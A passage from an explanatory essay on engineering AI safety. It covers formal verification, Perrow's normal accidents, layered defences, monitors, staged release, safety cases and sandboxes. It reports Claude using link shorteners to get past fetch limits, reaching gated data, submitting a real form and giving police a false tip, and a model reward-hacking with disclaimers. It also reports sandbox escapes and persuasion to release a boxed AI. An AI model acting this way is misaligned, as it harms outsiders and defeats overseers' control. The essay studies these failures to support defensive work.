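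Dickson thinks the worst threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he argues, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need accurate starting data. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

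Hatfield-Dodds makes the objection more briefly in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that developers who adopt the scheme still have to convince everyone that the world model matches the world, so they have only moved the problem "around a bit". He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also considers even a small language model, with a few billion weights, far too large for verification tools, which is consistent with the results of the contest.

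Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as everything in it is true. For example, a proof can use a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on the temperature, without predicting the temperature itself. For viruses, scientists could check whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell, which requires modelling a tiny patch of the cell's surface rather than a whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would never pass a virus that could infect people.

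This is a good answer to the demand for exact simulation, and the bounds on *p* and *q* work the same way. However, such a model is safe only if it leaves nothing out. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA, which a check on how viruses enter cells wouldn't catch. Omohundro's version avoids this difficulty by letting a DNA machine make only sequences that a safety board has already approved. That needs no model of the body, but the guarantee is only as good as the board's judgement, and the machine can't make anything new until the board approves it.

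Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave another reply. They reasoned that an AI could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if it could predict the world reliably, so if AI becomes that dangerous, good enough world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous AI could steer by watching and reacting, as a good pinball player does. Their stronger point is that every method of making AI safe relies on some assumptions about the world. A formal model at least puts those assumptions in writing, where others can challenge them.

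In the discussion below Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He complained that its supporters cite simple, closed systems to argue that it is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. Another participant thought it unfair to expect results within a year of the paper. Ammann had already conceded much of the complaint. She thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, and doesn't consider it promising for chatbots.

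Hatfield-Dodds also said that nobody who believed in such a guarantee would bother to monitor the system in use, which Ammann recommends. He is wrong, because the proof depends on the world model being right, and monitoring is how operators would find out if it isn't.

### Britain's attempt to build it

The British government's research agency ARIA is funding Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on these ideas. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in places such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

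Dalrymple has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for writing models and proofs. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that he expected it to acquire most of those abilities anyway. Ammann later replaced him as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices.

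In the new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme ends in 2027 and now concentrates on tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software and models. Neither director gave the difficulty of modelling the world as the reason for the change, but the programme has moved towards software, where the world model is simplest, as its critics would have advised.

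### When proofs become cheap

Producing proofs is the part of the plan that has gone best. In October 2026 Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days. Scientific American reported in 2015 that the original proof fills between 10,000 and 15,000 pages and has more than 100 authors. In November 2024 a user of the proof-checking program Lean had called a computer-checked version hopeless for people to attempt because of the proof's length, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI (Lean community, 2024).

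A checker verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the agents or read everything they wrote. People still have to read the statement of the theorem. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) showed that this takes only a few lines of Lean, on top of definitions of the groups it mentions. People also have to check those definitions, because if one were wrong, the agents would have proved a different theorem.

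The assumptions need checking too. Van Doorn wanted to write down the statement without proving everything it relied on, so he added an axiom under which any claim counts as true. That was a sensible shortcut for his purpose, but with the same axiom Lean would accept a proof that 1 equals 2. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people will need to audit these most carefully.

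That is a small job in group theory, because mathematicians agree on what a finite simple group is. Nobody has a comparable definition of harm. A thousand agents could prove that a chatbot meets a specification of harmless advice, but the proof would only be as good as the specification. The agents could help people improve the specification by finding cases where it gives an absurd answer, but people would still have to decide which answers are absurd.

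Automating proofs also doesn't make every true statement easy to prove. Axiom Math's agents had a human argument to follow, though it was very long and contained errors. No such argument exists for the behaviour of a large language model, so agents would have to find one by explaining how the model works. If parts of the model have no explanation shorter than running it, even the most skilled agents won't find a short proof. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, so agents may well find explanations that people have missed. For now, the evidence comes from tools rather than from proofs about large models. The runner-up in the 2026 verification contest, Vibecheck, was a program that two researchers built in two months using Anthropic's Claude. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and made no errors. But it settled just 111 of the 200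 problems on the small vision transformers, so it ran into much the same limits as tools that people had spent years writing.

Software benefits far more from proof, because its specifications are often clear. In the 2010s, an American defence programme showed that verified components could withstand determined attacks on real machines, including a helicopter. Writing the proofs took a lot of work, but AI can now do much of it. In 2025 Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall, a program that controls which connections can pass between networks, as a first demonstration.

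A proof that the test network was isolated could have prevented the 2026 incidents in which a setup mistake gave Anthropic's models internet access. "Nothing in this network can reach an outside address" is a precise specification, and engineers could prove it from the network's settings without understanding the model. The proof would hold however the model behaved, unless the network had a connection that the engineers had left out of their description.

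## Engineering practices that limit the harm from unpredicted behaviour

A firewall can protect outsiders from a model whose behaviour nobody can predict. Engineers in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power have taken the same approach for decades. They assume that something unforeseen will go wrong and try to limit the damage. People who study accidents disagree about how well this can work.

### Why some accidents are normal

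The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) partly in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, in which small faults combined in a way nobody had planned for. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because of an indicator light, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Other instrument readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

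Perrow blamed some serious accidents on complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. Coupling is tight when a process has so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but has simple interactions, while those in a university are complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected serious accidents however carefully people ran it. Extra safety devices might not help, because they add more parts that can interact. He wanted society to give up nuclear power. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he attributed other disasters to serious failures of management.

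An AI agent built on a large network is complex in Perrow's sense even before anyone connects it to other systems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, and so causes more normal accidents. Developers can do little about the complexity inside the network, but they can loosen the coupling. For example, they can make an agent wait for approval before it sends money, limit how much it spends, and keep copies of whatever it changes. If they can't loosen the coupling and the possible harm is enormous, Perrow's reasoning implies they shouldn't build the system.

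Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the power grid. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) reviews what these "high-reliability organisations" have in common. Their staff look for failures that haven't happened yet, distrust simple explanations and watch daily operations closely. They also practise improvising, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do. Dietterich concludes that in high-risk uses of AI, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends similar habits for researchers, supported by public audits.

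The researchers chose organisations with good records, so their findings can't show how often the same habits fail elsewhere. The technology in those organisations also changed slowly. A carrier's crew can land aircraft in much the same way thousands of times, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

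Anthropic's 2026 security breaches fit both accounts. Several faults combined, much as Perrow would have expected. The internet connection was open, there was a false statement that no connection existed, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. But any well-run organisation could have checked the connection before each test, which would have prevented the breaches.

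### Narrow tasks and limited permissions

Engineers give a program access only to the files, accounts and connections its task requires. The operating system enforces these limits, much as a web browser restricts the code it runs. In a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. After the breaches, it asked outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations with no connection except to the model, and to verify that restriction before every evaluation.

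A permission may allow more than its author realises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the limits were on length. A shortener turns a long web address into a short one, so permission to fetch short addresses in effect allowed Claude to fetch long ones too. Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website and found ways to reach data that required a token or a fee.

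Many of these cases involved ambiguous or impossible tasks. A narrow task therefore limits an agent's behaviour much better if the agent can complete it. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm before they begin that every challenge has a solution.

In October 2026 Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already done so for some of the riskiest cybersecurity tests, and it extended the ban after finding other incidents, including one in which Claude gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Europa Press reports that the ban will last until the company confirms that its safeguards and monitoring can stop such behaviour. Anthropic notes that the British institute also no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

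These bans protect outsiders, but they make the tests less like real use. Customers will connect their agents to the internet, and an agent that behaves well offline may not online. Simulated websites can make the tests somewhat more realistic, though a model may distinguish them from real ones.

### Components with narrow interfaces

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed getting the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services, each with a bounded task, instead of from one agent with broad goals. To develop a drug, for example, one service might suggest molecules, another might predict their side effects, and a third might plan how to make them. People would decide which molecules to produce. None of the services would need a long-term goal or control over the whole project.

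The interfaces between services matter as much as the division of work. A service that suggests molecules has little opportunity to mislead the others with a persuasive message if it can send only a list of atoms and bonds, whereas free text would also let it send them instructions. Computer-checked mathematics already uses a narrow interface. Agents may search for a proof in any way, but they have to submit it in a formal language, and a separate program accepts or rejects it.

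According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, which draws on Perrow's theory, decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex. Five components have 10 pairs that might interact, and 50 have 1,225. Narrow interfaces reduce the number of ways each pair can interact, but engineers still have to understand the interactions that remain. If the components are copies of one model, they may also share its mistakes.

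Drexler's proposal also works best when someone can divide the job in advance. Drug development has fairly clear stages, unlike a request to "sort out my travel problems". Companies have mostly given a single general model many tools. This is more convenient for open-ended work, but it gives one component much wider access than Drexler's design would.

### Independent layers and shared weaknesses

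Engineers often put several defences between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so that an accident happens only if they all fail. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that it had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added explicit limits in the instructions, checks that the environment is sealed, and a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape. The classifier can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

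Suppose that each of three layers fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose that once in 1,000 attempts a shared weakness disables every layer. Let *c* be the probability of the shared failure, and let *q* be the probability that a layer fails when the shared weakness doesn't occur. For *n* layers, the probability that they all fail is

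*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

With *c* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.009, each layer still fails about once in 100 attempts, but all three now fail together about once in 1,000. That is 1,000 times the rate given by multiplying their individual failure rates.

| Defences | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three layers with a shared weakness | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten layers with the same shared weakness | 1 in 1,000 |
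| Three layers with a shared weakness, and one without it | 1 in 100,000 |

Adding seven more layers of the same kind makes the system barely safer, while adding one that fails for different reasons makes it 100 times safer. Testing each layer separately can't show whether the layers fail for the same reasons, because their individual failure rates are the same either way. Engineers have to test the layers together, and confirming a failure rate this low would take millions of trials without a failure.

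Shared weaknesses are easy to create by accident. Under Anthropic's new guidance, evaluators should give their monitor a description of what the exercise allows. If the description wrongly says that every computer in the exercise is simulated, it could mislead the monitor and the model in the same way. A record of network traffic would be a better extra check, because it doesn't depend on the description.

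An agent that looks for gaps in order to finish a task can also make failures of different defences less independent, because it may keep trying until it finds a route past all of them. According to Anthropic's guidance, cybersecurity tests encourage this kind of persistence, and testers run them many thousands of times.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a few users, watches what happens, and gradually expands access. If something goes wrong, the company returns to an earlier version. Suppose people will eventually use a model a million times a day, and it fails once in 10,000 uses. If the company limits the model to 1% of that use for three days, it should expect about three failures, and has a 95% chance of at least one. A full release would cause about 300 failures in the same three days.

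Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) discusses Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to certain customers. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners first.

Developers can also roll back training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also kept adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company returned to a copy saved before the model learned these habits, losing three days of training. It also changed the environments that had produced the habits.

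Restoring an old model doesn't undo what the new one did. A company can't recall an email or remove malicious software from every computer that installed it. A small release may also not reveal failures that occur only in unusual circumstances, and selected partners may use a model quite differently from the public. Developers may also use a model before its public release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for its own programming and data generation while withholding it from general access.

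### Monitoring and incident reports

Monitors can stop some harmful actions before they happen and help people learn from the rest. But when harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 will raise about 1,009 alarms, and nine will be real. The people who check the alarms may get used to dismissing them.

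Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about its training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. When Anthropic added a classifier to catch escape attempts during training, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows why this precaution is needed.

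Searching old records is slower but can cover far more of them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three breaches. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records in which the model also had internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the company noticed these records and found a fourth breach, from January.

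A later search of 481 million records used a simple filter to look for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for closer review. The search found the four known breaches again, which is some evidence that it works. But the result for the other 98% of the records depends entirely on the filter, and the review relies on Claude to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

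Incident reports let one organisation learn from another's accidents. OpenAI's disclosure of its own escape prompted Anthropic's July search. According to Anthropic, METR's agreement lets it talk to employees, who may share confidential information, and examine records from outside the period of the breaches. Companies still choose how complete their reports are. Details that would help other developers may also help attackers. Anthropic left out some details and the names of the organisations affected by Claude's actions on real websites, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems.

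### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. To argue that an agent won't damage a customer's records, for example, they might claim that it rarely tries to, that its permissions prevent most kinds of damage, and that backups can repair the rest. A critic can then challenge each claim separately. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

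*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is close to a safety case for the models Anthropic had released by summer 2025. It judges the risk that the models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal team and METR each reviewed the argument. The report leaves out threats in which people deliberately misuse the models (Anthropic, 2025), so its conclusion is narrower than a general claim of safety.

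The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want to reach a particular conclusion. A British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, had a safety case. The official review found that the people who wrote it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. Outside reviewers can reduce this bias if they have enough access and can delay a release.

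Writing the argument down makes mistakes easier to correct. Three days after publishing its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that it had tested one key component of its monitoring system against deliberate attacks, not the whole system. A reader who relied on the first version could have trusted the monitoring too much.

A safety case also can't cover a danger its writers overlooked. Anthropic later acknowledged that its work on containment and monitoring had not covered evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. A safety case based on that work would have had the same gap.

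A safety case can also be doubtful even when each of its claims is likely to be true. If a case needs five claims to be true, and each is independently 95% likely, the case is only about 77% likely to hold. Shared doubts would raise that figure. If all five claims could fail only for the same reason, the case would be 95% likely to hold.

### Firm rules and taught judgement

Developers also try to limit harm by training a model to follow firm rules or to use judgement. Rule-following is easier to predict and check. In Gray Swan's test, an agent deleted a large file that another team was using. A rule against deleting files the agent hadn't created would have forbidden this, and a short program could check the agent's records for violations. But the same rule would stop an agent from clearing temporary files left behind by another program, even if that was its job. Good judgement could distinguish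 the two cases, though nobody could be sure in advance that the agent would have it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly relies on the model's judgement rather than on rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and are harder for a user to talk a model out of. But it warns that rules can't anticipate every situation, and that a model trained on a badly chosen rule may learn something broader from it. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help with emotional problems, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

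The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. They restrict only Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop others from doing the same things, so Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing to act. A command to prevent every such weapon, by contrast, could lead a model to take extreme measures.

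OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, relies more on an order of authority. OpenAI sets some rules that nobody else can override. Developers can direct the model within those rules, and users can direct it within the limits developers set. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the revision removed much of the detailed style guidance.

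Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, still sees the Model Spec as a document about principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasises character. He thinks the difference has, if anything, grown. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This is a serious problem for a method that relies on judgement, because a model needs judgement most in hard cases.

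The Spec calls for judgement but also limits it. A model needs judgement because following instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody foresaw. But if it privately decides what people "really" want, it takes the decision away from them. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

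One new rule addresses the mistake behind the 2026 breaches. Unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz asks why the rule mentions only side effects, when an action's direct effects may be just as real. The revision also prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly. But the revision moves the general principle of controlling side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this, though the answer he got from an AI model was that the change made no practical difference.

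Both documents work only if training instils what they describe. Their firm rules are easier to check than judgement, but they aren't guarantees, because the model may not follow them in unfamiliar situations. A firewall, by contrast, blocks a connection whatever the model has learned. When an action would be disastrous and engineers can describe it precisely, limiting the model's permissions is therefore much safer than telling it not to take that action.

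Under the constitution's ordinary guidance, Claude is meant to weigh many considerations together, which somewhat resembles Loosemore's weak constraints. The absolute prohibitions work the opposite way, since any one of them can settle a decision alone. The danger he saw in a single powerful rule is smaller here, because a prohibition that is too broad mostly causes needless refusals, and one that is too narrow leaves the cases it misses to the model's judgement, as they would be without the rule.

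### Stronger systems behind the same defences

Yudkowsky objects that containment that works on weak systems may fail on strong ones. A system that is better at hacking may find a flaw that the builders of its sandbox, or sealed test environment, missed. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models have already escaped from a sandbox by using a previously unknown vulnerability.

Containment can also fail through people, because a sealed system is useful only if someone reads its output, and that person might be persuaded to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in two text conversations with people who had been sure that nothing could persuade them to release it, and both let him out. He succeeded in only one of three later attempts and never published the conversations. They are therefore weak evidence about what a real system could do, but they show that some people overestimate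 their resistance to persuasion.

Barak and others who expect gradual progress argue that developers will have many chances to strengthen their defences. Each model can test the sandbox that will hold the next one. Anthropic has used its models to search for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it began developing Mythos Preview. It now asks outside testers to check a sandbox before an evaluation by having a model try to escape it, under close supervision and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

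Using an older model to search a sandbox for flaws helps most if the next model is only slightly better at finding them, but even a small difference can matter. Suppose a sandbox has 10 flaws that the new model could use, and the older model has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds all 10 is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that the new model would still have a way out. Testers also have to trust the older model to report what it finds.

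Some defences depend much less on the gap between models. A computer with no network hardware can't reach the internet, however capable its software is, and a correct proof that a network is isolated holds for a strong model as well as a weak one. But strict isolation suits tests and research better than commercial agents, which have to send messages, change files and spend money. For those agents, gradual progress helps only if developers fix the failures they find before they increase an agent's abilities or access. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some training and releases, but that neither was stopping.
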